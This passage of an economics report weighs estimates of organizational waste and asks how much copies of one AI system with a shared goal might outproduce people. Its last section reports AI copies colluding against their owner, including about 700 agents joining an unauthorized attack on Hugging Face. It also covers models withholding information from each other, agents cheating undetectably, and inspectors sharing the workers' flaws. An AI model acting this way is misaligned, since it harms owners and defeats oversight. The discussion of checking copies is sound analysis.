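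Now suppose someone at A mistakenly records 40 computer hours instead of 60. The best mix to compare with C then appears to be two-thirds of A's method and one-third of B's, which would take 33.3 hours of each input. C's score drops to 0.67, although nothing at C has changed. The usual form of data envelopment analysis makes no allowance for such errors or for luck, so a mistake in the records of a branch on the frontier can change the score of every branch compared with it.

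*Stochastic frontier analysis* does allow for luck and errors. It describes each firm's cost as

ln(cost) = ln(frontier cost) + *v* + *u*,

where *v* is noise, which is as likely to lower costs as to raise them, and *u* is inefficiency, which can only raise them. Inefficiency therefore makes the pattern of costs lopsided, with more firms far above the frontier than far below it. The method uses this lopsidedness to estimate how widely *v* and *u* vary, and then splits each firm's gap between them.

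For example, a firm's costs might be 0.20 above the frontier in logarithms, or about 22 percent. A common assumption is that noise, *v*, follows a bell curve and inefficiency, *u*, follows the upper half of one. If both full curves have a standard deviation of 0.1, the method attributes about 0.11 of the gap to inefficiency and 0.09 to noise. If the noise curve were half as wide, the method would attribute 0.16 to inefficiency. Nobody observes either part directly, so the split depends on the assumed curves.

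Measured inefficiency also depends on the assumed relationship between costs and output. In one banking study that Berger and Humphrey cite, a more flexible formula cut measured inefficiency from 10 to 5 percent of costs. With the rigid formula, errors from its poor fit had shown up as inefficiency in the banks.

### Banks and insurers

Berger and Humphrey surveyed 130 studies of banks, insurers and other financial institutions in 21 countries. The 188 estimates they gathered of average efficiency at American banks had a mean of 0.79, so a typical bank could have produced the same output with 79 percent of its resources. It wasted the other 21 percent, which means it used 1.27 times the resources it needed. The mean for American insurers was also 0.79.

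The estimates for American banks ranged from 0.31 to 0.97, partly because the studies used different methods. Studies using data envelopment analysis or a closely related method averaged 0.72, while those using stochastic frontiers and similar methods averaged 0.84. The corresponding multipliers are 1.39 and 1.19.

The methods also rank banks' efficiency differently. Two studies each ranked a set of American banks using both data envelopment analysis and stochastic frontiers. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.02, almost no agreement, in the study of smaller banks and between 0.44 and 0.59 in the study of larger ones. Berger and Humphrey conclude that industry averages are more reliable than rankings of individual firms. That is reasonable, but similar averages are only limited reassurance, because two methods can reach them while counting different things as waste.

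### Factories in the same narrow industry

The gaps are even larger in manufacturing. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson 2010) compares factories by *total factor productivity*, their output relative to all measured inputs taken together. In a typical narrowly defined American industry, a factory at the 90th percentile produces 1.92 times as much as one at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In China and India, the ratio is more than 5.

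A loss multiplier of 1.92 would be right only for the factory at the 10th percentile. If the logarithm of productivity follows a bell curve, the median factory is halfway between the 10th and 90th percentiles on a log scale. Matching the 90th percentile would then multiply its output by √1.92, or 1.39, but matching the 75th would multiply it by only 1.19, so the estimated loss depends heavily on the benchmark the economist picks.

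Productivity gaps between factories last too long to be mostly luck. A factory's lead or lag typically shrinks by only 20 to 40 percent from one year to the next. But a lasting gap is not necessarily waste, because skilled workers and good locations also last. Syverson calls productivity "a measure of our ignorance" because it includes everything that affects output but is missing from the data. If two factories each report 1,000 hours of work and one has better-trained staff, the difference in training appears as a difference in productivity.

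Prices also distort the figures, because most surveys record sales instead of quantities. A cement plant with no competitor nearby can charge 10 percent more than others and look 10 percent more productive. But more efficient factories tend to charge less, as the Portuguese pullover makers did after they added a layer of management, and this hides part of their advantage. The second effect is larger, so factories differ even more in productivity when it is measured by physical output than by sales.

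Even the basic records are doubtful. Rotemberg and White (2021), in *Plant-to-Table(s and Figures)*, compared what American factories originally reported to the Census Bureau with the cleaned data that most researchers use. Productivity varied much more in the original reports. Some of the extra variation must come from mistakes on the forms, but the bureau's corrections could also make factories look more alike than they are.

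Management explains part of the gap. *What Drives Differences in Management?* (Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 32,000 American factories about whether they used structured management practices, such as setting targets and tracking results. These practices accounted for about a fifth of the spread in productivity, roughly as much as research and development and twice as much as information technology. If the same share applies to Syverson's ratio, good management would raise output by about 14 percent between the 10th and 90th percentiles. Two-fifths of the variation in management was between factories of the same firm, so many firms had not spread their own best practices to all their sites. The survey can't rule out that better factories simply find it easier to adopt such practices.

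### Consultants in Indian textile plants

The experiment in *Does management matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) avoids that problem. The researchers arranged free advice from a large consulting firm for randomly chosen plants belonging to Indian textile companies. The consultants spent a month diagnosing problems and four months helping the plants adopt better practices, while the comparison plants got only the diagnosis. The study covered 17 firms and 38 practices, according to IPA's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*.

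Productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year, as the plants made fewer faulty goods, ran more efficiently and held less stock. Without the advice, they had been producing 15 percent less than they could have. This is much stronger evidence of X-inefficiency than a gap between different firms, because the plants that got help were chosen at random. However, it comes from few firms, and someone else paid for the advice, so an organization that had to pay its own consultants would gain less.

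Bloom and colleagues concluded that the owners had not adopted these practices mainly because they did not know about them or did not believe they would be profitable. Owners and staff who shared every goal could have suffered the same loss, because it came from a lack of knowledge.

Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the plants after nine years and found, in *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020), that the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. One of the researchers explained in a World Bank blog post that the comparison plants had dropped many of theirs too, so a gap of 19.7 percentage points in the use of the practices remained. The firms often blamed managers leaving and directors not having enough time. These explanations fit a loss of knowledge and attention better than shirking.

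Many practices had spread to other plants of the same firm, but few had spread between firms. A firm has good reason to share a better method with its own plants, but little reason to share it with a competitor. Some of what looks like ignorance across an industry may therefore arise because firms have competing interests, even where each firm is well run.

### Iron ore from Brazil

For nearly a century, the iron ore mines around the Great Lakes sold to nearby steel mills without foreign competition. In the early 1980s, with the steel industry in crisis, Brazilian producers offered to deliver ore to Chicago for much less than the local price. *What Determines Productivity?* (Schmitz 2005) examines how the American and Canadian mines responded.

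Output per hour at the mines doubled within a few years, after hardly changing in the previous decade. The mines also got over 50 percent more ore from the same materials. Schmitz attributes much of the improvement to new work rules, which raised effort per hour and removed redundant work. For example, if the old rules required an operator to wait for a mechanic whenever a machine needed a small repair, letting the operator do the repair himself would reduce the hours needed to produce the same ore. Everyone at the mines presumably knew before the rules changed that this would save labor.

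*Competitive Pressure and Labor Productivity* compares mines around the world to check that the cause was competition and not, say, better machinery that became available everywhere. Steel production fell by about a third around the Atlantic but very little around the Pacific. Iron ore is expensive to ship relative to its value, so the slump put much more pressure on Atlantic producers. Most of them doubled their output per hour, while Pacific producers improved little.

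Doubling output per hour cuts total costs by less than half, because labor is only one of those costs. If labor made up 40 percent of a mine's costs, halving the hours for each ton would save 20 percent of the total, a multiplier of 1.25 before counting the savings on materials.

Greenwood and Weiss (2013), in *Mining Surplus*, model the mines as dividing their surplus profits between owners and unions until competition removed the surplus. As Stigler might have said, the old rules that required more workers would then have let workers take their share of the surplus as jobs and an easier pace. But paying the same people higher wages instead would have reduced output less. The loss came from a conflict between owners and workers, so it is more clearly an agency cost than the Indian loss.

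### What the best firms lose too

The distance from the frontier is therefore a poor measure of agency and coordination costs. It can overstate them because it includes data errors and differences in skill, equipment and knowledge. It can also understate them, because even the best firm has supervisors, meetings and internal politics.

Suppose that three firms with identical inputs could each produce 100 units without agency or coordination losses, but actually produce 90, 81 and 72. A frontier study would use the first firm as its benchmark and find an average loss of 10 percent, when the true average is 19 percent. The study would also miss any further loss that all three shared, as the estimate for Italian purchasing does.

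Berger and Humphrey's survey contains a real case of this kind. When researchers compared banks only with the best banks in their own country, American banks scored 0.79 on average and banks elsewhere 0.75. Two other studies measured the financial firms of several rich countries against a common frontier, and the United States came second to last in both. American banks seem to have shared some disadvantage that comparing them only with each other could not reveal. Regulation may explain part of it, since a bank has to follow its country's laws however well its staff work together.

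## Why the estimates cannot be added into one total

Frontier studies estimate that, on average, a typical American bank wastes about 21 percent of its resources, and other researchers have put large percentages on supervision, bureaucracy and low effort. These estimates cannot be added into one total. The list below includes Gallup's updated estimate that low engagement costs $10 trillion a year, from *Global Employee Engagement Falls to Lowest Level Since 2020* (2026).

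| Estimate | Percentage | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Guard labor in the United States | 26 | Labor force |
| Waste at American banks | 21 | Resources used |
| Trees not planted on fixed wages | 17 | Output on piece rates |
| Excess bureaucracy | 17 | US GDP |
| Low engagement | 9 | World GDP |
| Fraud | 5 | Revenue |

These estimates add up to 95 percent, which would give a loss multiplier of 20. Adding the 23 percent of working hours that HCL's staff spent in meetings and calls brings the total to 118 percent, which would mean that organizations have negative output.

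### Percentages of different things

A share of the labor force has to be converted before it can be compared with a share of output. Without prisoners and the unemployed, guard labor is about a fifth of American employees, according to Bowles and Jayadev. Suppose all of these people could move into production. There would be 100 production workers for every 80 today, or 25 percent more, but they would have to share the same machines and buildings. If output rises with labor to the power 0.6, the rule of thumb used earlier to check Gallup's figure, the gain is

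(100/80)^0.6 − 1 ≈ 14 percent.

The equivalent loss is 12.5 percent of potential output, well below the original 20 percent. The gain would get closer to 25 percent if employers added machines for the extra workers, but they would have to pay for the machines.

Hamel's estimate of the cost of bureaucracy as a share of GDP can't be used as it stands, because he and Zanini assumed that each of 21.4 million people would produce $141,000 in a new job, however many others moved at the same time. Their figures imply that the productive workforce would grow by about 17 percent. If output scales with the workforce raised to the same power of 0.6, output would grow by only 10 percent.

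Losses stated as shares of revenue usually have to be adjusted upward to give shares of value added. A shop with $1 million in sales that pays its suppliers $700,000 adds $300,000 of value. If it loses 1 percent of its revenue, or $10,000, that is 3.3 percent of the value it adds. The two percentages would be nearly the same for a law firm, which buys little from suppliers.

### One supervisor in several estimates

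Even if all the estimates used the same base, adding them would count some losses more than once. Suppose a supervisor earns $80,000 a year and spends a quarter of her time in meetings where she checks on her staff's progress. A count of guard labor includes her whole salary. A study of office communication includes the $20,000 of it that pays for her time in those meetings, and a study of administrative overhead may include her whole salary again. If rival firms produce the same output without someone in her job, a frontier study also counts her labor, because her firm uses more labor than they do.

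Frontier studies lead to the most double counting, because they measure the gap between firms whatever its cause. If one restaurant's waiters steal more than another's, the difference between the restaurants' costs already includes the extra theft, so adding a separate figure for theft counts it twice.

Researchers can avoid double counting within a single study, as Bowles and Jayadev did with the supervisors of prison guards. Nobody has done this across the literature, and the published figures rarely have enough detail for a reader to do it.

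### Less checking, more theft

Some costs are high only where others are low. Imagine two warehouses that are identical except that one checks its staff much more closely.

| | Few checks | Many checks |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checks | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Theft | $60,000 | $15,000 |
| Owner's total cost | $70,000 | $65,000 |

Adding the theft at the first warehouse to the cost of checks at the second gives $110,000, though neither owner loses more than $70,000. Adding the cost of teacher absence in rural Rajasthan, where employers hardly checked attendance, to the cost of supervisors in the United States would be the same mistake.

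Adding the cost of checks to the cost of theft is correct within one warehouse, as in the earlier example of the shop and its hired manager. But the second owner can't save both amounts with the staff she has. Cutting her checks to the first warehouse's level would save $40,000 but lead to $45,000 more theft.

Real organizations also move from one column toward the other. In the cases fraud examiners reported to ACFE, 80 percent of victims changed their anti-fraud controls after discovering the fraud. Organizations that already had such controls tended to lose less and detect fraud sooner, although they may also have been better run in other ways.

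### Whose loss it is

The warehouse owners' losses also differ from lost output. If staff steal goods they would otherwise have bought, the theft is mostly a transfer from the owner to them, whereas checking takes up labor that could have produced something. If we count only the checks, the first warehouse wastes $10,000 and the second wastes $50,000, even though the second owner is $5,000 better off than the first.

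A total therefore has to measure either losses to the principal or losses of output. The list at the start of this section mixes the two, since the fraud figure is a loss to the principal and the tree figure is a loss of output.

### Each problem where it is worst

Researchers tend to study a problem where it is easy to find, which can inflate a total even if every study is accurate. Suppose five firms each lose 15 percent of their potential output to one problem and 1 percent to each of four others, and the main problem is different at each firm. Each firm loses 19 percent in total. If researchers study each problem at the firm where it is worst, they report five losses of 15 percent, which add up to 75 percent.

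Several of the best-known estimates draw on cases where losses were likely to be unusually large. ACFE asks examiners for their largest case, and the restaurants that bought theft-detection software probably already suspected their waiters.

The benchmarks are also selected for doing well on a single measure. Hamel and Zanini compare ordinary companies with a few that have hardly any managers, and a study of meetings might use companies that hold hardly any meetings. It may be impossible for one company to match both benchmarks, since staff who manage themselves have to meet to agree on schedules.

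### Combining losses on a common base

If several losses are all shares of the same potential output, we can put rough bounds on their total. For losses of 20, 10 and 5 percent, the total depends on how much they overlap.

| How the losses relate | Combined loss | Loss multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Complete overlap | 20% | 1.25 |
| Independent and proportional | 31.6% | 1.46 |
| No overlap | 35% | 1.54 |

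If the estimates overlap completely, the 20 percent already includes the two smaller losses, just as a gap between two restaurants' costs includes theft.

Independent losses each take a share of whatever the others leave. Say a workshop could make 100 chairs a week. Absence takes away a fifth of the working hours, which leaves enough for 80 chairs. The people who do turn up are idle for a tenth of their time, which leaves 72, and they spoil a twentieth of the chairs they make, which leaves 68.4. The combined loss is

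1 − (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95) = 31.6 percent.

If the losses do not overlap, each one reduces a separate part of the original 100 chairs, as when three departments of the workshop fall short by 20, 10 and 5 chairs.

The assumption about overlap matters much more when the losses are large. Three losses of 30 percent give a multiplier of 1.43 if they overlap completely, 2.9 if they are independent and 10 if they don't overlap at all. Adding large percentages assumes no overlap, so it can produce a tenfold gain that comes mostly from that assumption.

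The total loss could exceed 35 percent, because fixing one problem may not raise output until another is fixed too. Suppose the workshop has enough wood for only 80 chairs and enough labor for only 80. Adding just wood or just labor would not produce another chair, so an experiment that added only one would find no loss. Adding enough of both would raise output to 100 chairs.

### Waste in American health care

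Researchers have tried harder to add up waste in health care than in any other industry. In *Waste in the US Health Care System*, Shrank, Rogstad and Parekh (2019) collected 71 estimates from 54 publications, converted them to national figures in 2019 dollars and sorted them into six categories. They also looked for evidence of how much each kind of waste could be reduced if successful programs spread nationwide.

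| Category | Waste, $ billion a year | Possible savings, $ billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative complexity | 266 | No studies found |
| Prices that are too high | 231–241 | 81–91 |
| Poor delivery of care | 102–166 | 44–93 |
| Unnecessary treatment | 76–101 | 13–29 |
| Fraud and abuse | 59–84 | 23–31 |
| Poor coordination of care | 27–78 | 30–38 |
| **Total** | **760–935** | **191–282** |

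Shrank and colleagues describe the total waste as about 25 percent of health spending. It is 20 to 24 percent of the $3.82 trillion they use for total spending, so their description fits only the top of the range. The possible savings that have some evidence behind them are 5 to 7 percent of spending. If the country could spend the freed money on care at the same cost, it would get 1.25 to 1.32 times as much care by eliminating all the waste, but only 1.05 to 1.08 times as much by making those savings.

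The six categories come from earlier work, including Berwick and Hackbarth's *Eliminating Waste in US Health Care*. Berwick and Hackbarth assigned each wasteful behavior to at most one category, which made simple addition possible, but they said they had not tried to estimate how the categories affect each other. Their total for 2011 ranged from $558 billion to $1,263 billion. Much of that range came from administrative complexity, which they put at $107 billion to $389 billion.

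Unless each dollar of waste is assigned to only one category, a total can count it twice. Suppose a hospital charges $1,000 for a scan that should cost $400, and the patient didn't need it. A study of unnecessary treatment would count $1,000 of waste and a study of prices would count $600, so adding them would give $1,600 of waste for a $1,000 scan. Clear definitions prevent this only if every study included in the total uses them. The health economist Mac McCullough, speaking at a workshop reported in the National Academies' *U.S. Health Care Expenditures* (2023), noted that the usual categories overlap and depend on each other. The estimates he cited for 2019 ranged from $601 billion to $1,905 billion.

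Reducing one category of waste can also increase another. Insurers often make doctors get approval before giving an expensive treatment. Shrank and colleagues count $250 million of possible savings from these approvals under unnecessary treatment. But the approvals create paperwork, and the researchers acknowledge that insurers' attempts to reduce other waste can cause administrative complexity.

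High prices are largely a transfer from patients and insurers to drug companies and hospitals. Berwick wrote in an editorial that what Shrank and colleagues call "waste", others call "income" (Los Angeles Times, *There’s enormous waste in U.S. healthcare*, 2019). Excluding the high-prices category reduces the total to between $529 billion and $695 billion, or 14 to 18 percent of spending.

The waste and savings columns aren't fully consistent with each other either. For poor coordination of care, the lowest estimate of possible savings is higher than the lowest estimate of waste, because the two come from different studies. Where Shrank and colleagues found no usable estimate of a kind of waste, they used the expected savings from a proposed reform for both columns. So $61 billion to $71 billion of high prices appears in both, as if all of it could be recovered.

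Other features of the method make the total too low. It leaves out children's care, and its fraud figures cover only Medicare, the public insurance program that mainly serves older people.

It is harder to say how much of the remaining waste anyone could remove. Most of the studies of savings did not subtract what the programs cost to run, so the net savings would be smaller than $191 billion to $282 billion. But that range includes no savings from the largest category of waste, because Shrank and colleagues found no studies of how to reduce it. Some waste is also hard to recognize in advance. Katherine Baicker, another economist at the National Academies workshop, pointed out that an MRI scan may do nothing for one patient and lead to a life-saving diagnosis for another.

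The estimate of possible savings is also based on insurers, hospitals and drug companies keeping their present interests. If they all shared a goal, they could do without much of the paperwork between them. The 5 to 7 percent is therefore what reformers might save, and divided goals could cost considerably more.

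## What the estimates imply for AI copies with shared goals

An organization staffed by copies of one AI system might avoid the conflicts of interest that health care reformers have to work around, if the copies really shared a goal. Judging by the losses economists have found in human organizations, such copies might get about a quarter more done than the same number of equally able people, or about twice as much on generous assumptions.

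### Loyal copies

Shulman wrote about *emulations*, his term for software copies of human brains. A developer would save an emulation's state and test its loyalty with psychological examinations, staged temptations and direct inspection of the software. Every copy made from that saved state would start with the same loyalties, so one round of tests would cover them all. Copies might change their values as their experiences diverged. To prevent this, each would agree to be deleted after a limited time, and a fresh copy would take its place.

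Much of the productivity gain Shulman describes comes from avoiding fatigue, distraction and boredom rather than from preventing shirking. A firm could save an emulation when it is working at its best, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete the copy afterward. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Loyal emulations would accept deletion, which selfish ones would try to escape. Human firms cannot copy their workers, so the losses economists have measured do not include this gain. An AI system that was never a human brain may not tire, in which case it would gain less from this method.

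In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel imagines AI copies of Google's chief executive replacing its 30,000 middle managers. A central copy would absorb what all the others learned. Every copy would pursue the firm's profits, and the copies would rarely misunderstand each other because they would exchange internal data directly instead of using words. But Patel thinks the agency problem between managers and shareholders would get worse, since the AI managers would know everything about the company while its owners would know as little as they do now.

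### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Shulman in the Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs*. He agreed that creatures with the same values can coordinate better, "but perhaps not by much". Even agents with identical values can coordinate poorly, as in the example of the trucking dispatcher who doesn't know which depot has a load.

Hanson also thinks shared values would be hard to maintain. The parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, and their values may change as they do. He notes that values are more uniform within a team or firm than across a nation, which suggests that uniformity is harder to achieve at larger scales. Replacing every copy with the same original would keep values uniform but lose what the copies had learned. The copy that is best on average may also be worse at each job than a copy that has specialized in it.

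Replacing copies more often leaves less time for work, because each new copy has to read up on its job. If the reading takes an hour and a copy is deleted after ten hours, it spends a tenth of its time reading. If it is deleted after a hundred hours, it spends a hundredth, but it has ten times as long to drift. Shulman suggests saving a new version once a copy has learned the job. But that version has had time to change, so someone would have to test it again.

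Hanson's other objection is that contracts and property rights already provide most of the benefits. An emulation could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Copies would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from other people's copies, and using them among themselves too would cost little more.

The tree-planting experiment partly supports him, since a piece rate is a better contract. But the piece rate worked because trees are easy to count. Nobody can write such a contract for a manager who has to choose between two projects, so shared goals would be most useful in jobs like that.

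### Which losses would disappear

Whether a loss would survive among copies depends on its cause.

| Loss | Effect of shared goals | Effect of copying |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld effort | Removes it | None |
| Theft and fraud by insiders | Removes it | None |
| Internal policing | Removes it | None |
| Lobbying and self-serving decisions | Removes it | None |
| Turnover | Reduces it a little | Reduces it |
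| Training | None | Reduces it |
| Dispersed information | None by itself | None by itself |
| Errors | None by itself | None by itself |
| Scheduling | None by itself | None by itself |

Copying reduces turnover costs because a replacement can start at once. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that an owner could immediately replace a deleted digital mind with a fully trained copy of the newest version. Copying also lowers the training cost per worker. If training one copy costs $1 million and 10,000 copies use the result, the cost is $100 each. Each copy would still have to learn the details of its own job, such as which customers pay late.

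Copying could make errors worse. Suppose a worker makes a mistake in 5 percent of reports, and a reviewer with different weaknesses misses 5 percent of those mistakes. Only one report in 400 goes out with a mistake. If the reviewer is a copy of the worker and misses everything the worker missed, one report in 20 goes out with a mistake. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, warn that the mistakes of identical agents may not cancel out across a firm or an economy. They cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010 as an example of what can follow. Automated trading programs probably worsened the crash, which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

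### Low, middle and high estimates

To turn the table into a multiplier, we can compare a human organization with one made up of the same number of copies. The calculation assumes that:

- the copies are as able as the people, work at the same speed for the same hours, and have the same equipment
- they fully share the owner's goal, and nobody spends time checking them
- they lose as much as people do to dispersed information, errors and scheduling
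- hours that the organization no longer spends on policing go into production
- each loss takes a share of what the other losses leave, like the independent losses in the chair workshop.

Potential output here means what the people would produce without the five losses below, but with their usual coordination problems.

| Loss, as a percentage of potential output | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
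| Withheld effort | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Internal policing | 2 | 5 | 16 |
| Theft and fraud by insiders | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Lobbying and self-serving decisions | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Turnover and training | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| **Combined loss** | **8.8** | **19.5** | **48.8** |
| **Loss multiplier** | **1.10** | **1.24** | **1.95** |

The percentages are judgments based on uneven evidence. For withheld effort, the middle figure is a little over half the loss under fixed wages in tree planting and windshield repair. It is lower because firms with more to gain from piece rates are more likely to try them. The high figure is close to the share of teaching days lost in Rajasthan, which is far more than most private firms could lose and survive.

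The middle figure for policing uses the earlier guess that control takes about 8 percent of the labor force, and assumes that output rises with labor to the power 0.6. The low figure halves that share. The high figure treats all supervision as control and assumes enough equipment for every former supervisor to produce as much as anyone else.

The low figure for theft counts everything stolen as a transfer. The high figure is almost certainly an overestimate, because it accepts the fraud examiners' estimate of 5 percent of revenue and counts all of it as lost output.

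The estimates for lobbying have the weakest evidence. The middle estimate is the 1 percent of output lost to badly divided investment in an earlier example, plus some wasted management time. The high estimate is somewhat below the discount that investors once seemed to put on diversified companies, though most of that discount probably had other causes.

The middle and high figures for turnover and training are the two earlier estimates for Safelite, one based on new installers' lower output and the other on the consultants' method.

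How much the losses overlap matters most in the high case, where the multiplier ranges from 1.33 with complete overlap to 2.6 with none. In the middle case, it ranges only from 1.11 to 1.27. Shared goals account for nearly all of the gain. Without the savings on turnover and training, the middle multiplier would still be 1.22.

Even the high case is well below the 90 percent loss that a tenfold advantage would require. To reach 90 percent, the human organization would also have to lose four-fifths of its remaining output to poor coordination, while the copies lost nothing to it.

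### How well copies share information

If Patel is right about miscommunication, the multiplier should be larger. If people lost 20 percent of their remaining potential to coordination and copies lost none, the copies would gain another factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25. That would raise the middle multiplier to 1.55 and the high one to 2.44.

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) gives some reasons to expect a gain like this. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could gather all the knowledge in an economy, because so much of it concerns a particular time and place or is hard to put into words. AI can record more of this knowledge, and a central system can process far more of it at once than a human executive can.

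Their model has *N* local managers and a headquarters that can coordinate only *K* of the managers' branches. Coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra investment by λ. Without headquarters, she could get only a fraction α of the uncoordinated value. If the managers are alike, central ownership is sure to be better whenever

λ > (*N*/*K*) × [1 + α × (*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)].

Suppose there are 100 branches and α is 0.2. Then λ has to exceed 2.4 if headquarters can handle 50 of them, but only 1.2 if AI lets it handle all 100. The formula includes α because a manager who owns her branch can fall back on it if she quarrels with headquarters, which encourages her to invest in it. Copies with a shared goal would not need that encouragement, so the case for running them centrally is stronger than the formula implies.

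Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe limits that would remain. A message from Earth to Mars and back takes at least four minutes, so a machine on Mars has to make urgent decisions itself. Rare situations leave little data for a central system to learn from. Nobody can foresee every situation, so local systems may need the authority to act on their own. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy if AI keeps improving.

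The copies also have to read what they send each other. If each of 100 copies writes ten pages a day and reads everything the others write, each has to read 990 pages a day. At some point it is better for them not to know everything, and they then face the same problem as the dispatcher, who has to decide which calls are worth making.

Copies of current AI models work together much less well than the copies in Patel's imagined company. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models problems that a single copy could usually solve when it had all the facts. They then divided the facts between two copies of the same model, which could exchange messages. Following Marschak's theory of teams, they measured how far the pair's score fell below the single copy's. The weakest models lost about half their score, and more capable models lost less. Copies often stated facts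 that neither had been given, failed to ask for what they lacked, or accepted an answer without checking it.

If copies lost 50 percent this way and people lost 20 percent, coordination differences alone would cut the copies' output to 0.5/0.8, or about 63 percent, of the people's. The middle multiplier would fall from 1.24 to 0.78, so the human organization would produce more. Sun and colleagues did not test people on the same problems, though, so the 20 percent is only an illustration. Newer models have since overtaken most of the ones they tested and probably lose less. Simple instructions aimed at the common mistakes also recovered a substantial part of the loss.

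Larger groups of agents seem to do worse. *Silo-Bench* (2026) compares groups of agents with a single agent that has all the information, and every model it covers got worse as the number of agents rose. The agents often collected the facts they needed but failed to combine them. They also communicated less in larger groups, even though they needed to communicate more.

Timing is another difficulty. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), teams of identical agents scored only about 6 percent overall. They were better at handing a job from one agent to another than at acting at the same moment. Part of the failure came from poor spatial reasoning, which also affects agents working alone, so the 6 percent score doesn't show how much was lost to coordination alone.

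An organization of copies could avoid some of these problems by giving a whole job to one copy. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 200 tasks attempted by seven systems that divided work among several AI agents. The systems often did little better than one agent working alone. But a single copy can't hold everything a large company knows, so it can take on a whole job only if the job is small enough.

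### Whether copies would share a goal

Identical minds can want different things. If two copies of a selfish man each want to be rich, they will fight over the money. Copies share a goal only if they want the same outcome regardless of which of them benefits. Shulman therefore assumes emulations that are willing to sacrifice themselves for a common aim, and he thinks some people already have values and beliefs that would make them willing to do so.

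Giving every copy the same instructions may not be enough either. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) set ten instances of the same model to work for 20 rounds and told them all to maximize the group's revenue. Each instance needed facts that the others held to finish its tasks, and each could send facts without penalty. A simple program that always asked for what it needed and sent what others requested completed 204 tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79 percent as many, OpenAI's o3 17 percent and the weakest model 6 percent.

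To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When a program answered every request, o3 reached 95 percent of the maximum, so it was able to ask for facts and finish tasks. When a program made the requests and o3 had to answer them, it reached only 15 percent, because it failed to send facts even though withholding them gained it nothing.

Some of these failures may have come from confusion rather than unwillingness to share. A smaller model, o3-mini, reached 50 percent when it handled everything itself but only 17 percent when a program made the requests. If unwillingness were the only problem, automating the requests should not have made it do worse. But a small bonus for sharing did help the models that had withheld facts, and copies with a shared goal should not need such an incentive. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may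 behave differently.

Hadfield and Koh raise the more general difficulty that developers cannot be sure what goal an AI system is pursuing, because they train it without being able to specify exactly what they want. Most people dislike work, but a developer could in principle design a system that has no reason to shirk and so needs no monitoring. In practice, the developer could not be sure of having done so. They also cite research that questions whether language models have stable preferences at all.

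Copies may also share a goal with each other but not with the people they work for. In July 2026, for example, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an unauthorized attack on the company Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarizes an investigation with METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems.

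If AI copies share a goal that conflicts with the owner's, the result could be worse for the owner than ordinary shirking. If 2 percent of job applicants are thieves, a firm that hires 1,000 people will have about 20 thieves, and the other 980 employees may notice them. A firm that runs 1,000 copies of one applicant has a 98 percent chance of having no thieves and a 2 percent chance of having 1,000. The average is 20 thieves for both firms, but if the copies are thieves, the second firm has no honest employee to report them.

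### The cost of checking

An owner who can't be sure of the copies' goals has to check them, and the multipliers don't account for that checking. If checking uses 5 percent of the copies' work, the middle multiplier falls from 1.24 to 1.18. In the low case, checking would eliminate the gain if it used 9 percent of their work.

Checking AI copies could be cheaper than checking people. A thorough test that costs $10 million and covers a million copies of the same saved state costs $10 per copy. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests using a digital inspector that looks at everything on a private computer, reports any crime and then discards its memory of the visit. A company could let such an inspector in without worrying about its trade secrets, which it couldn't do with a human auditor.

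But an owner also has to trust the inspector, and an inspector that is a copy of the workers may share the flaw it is supposed to find. Human inspectors would have different weaknesses, but Hadfield and Koh warn that AI agents may be able to cheat in ways that people can't detect. The owner might use a different AI system as the inspector, but then differing goals could again be a problem.

### Organizations that do not exist

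The gain could exceed the high multiplier, because agency costs also prevent some organizations from existing or growing. A shop owner might earn $50,000 a year from a second branch if she could run it herself. If a hired manager would cost her $60,000 in theft and neglect, she won't open it, and a study of existing shops would miss the lost $50,000. An owner with trustworthy copies of herself could open that branch and perhaps a hundred more.

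Hadfield and Koh say that the usual limits on a firm's size, such as agency problems and communication difficulties, might be weaker for AI. If so, firms could become much larger and spread into many industries. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect larger firms. This growth could matter a good deal, because in the earlier example of specialists who had to talk to each other, the gain from easier communication was about twice as large when the group could grow.

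Another of Shulman's examples is a company that spends heavily to improve an emulation and may never recover the money if people can copy the result for free. Patents would help, but courts would find them hard to enforce. Copies loyal to the company could refuse to make unauthorized copies of themselves, which might make the research profitable.

### Secrecy and conflict

Productivity figures also leave out advantages that matter mainly against an opponent, such as secrecy. Suppose 1,000 people know a secret and each has an independent 1 percent chance of deliberately revealing it in a given year. The chance that all of them keep it for the year is 0.99^1000, or less than 1 in 20,000. Copies that all wanted to keep the secret would have no reason to reveal it, but an argument that persuaded one copy to talk would probably persuade the others too.

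Shulman's most extreme example is a war in which one side can destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attackers. Selfish people would not want to take that risk. Loyal copies might accept it if they expected the survivors to replace the dead with new copies. Hanson doubts that coordination requires such closely shared values, even in war, and human armies do use pay, discipline and patriotism to get people to risk their lives. But if Shulman is right, the copies' advantage would come from their willingness to accept losses, which a 24 percent gain in output would not measure.

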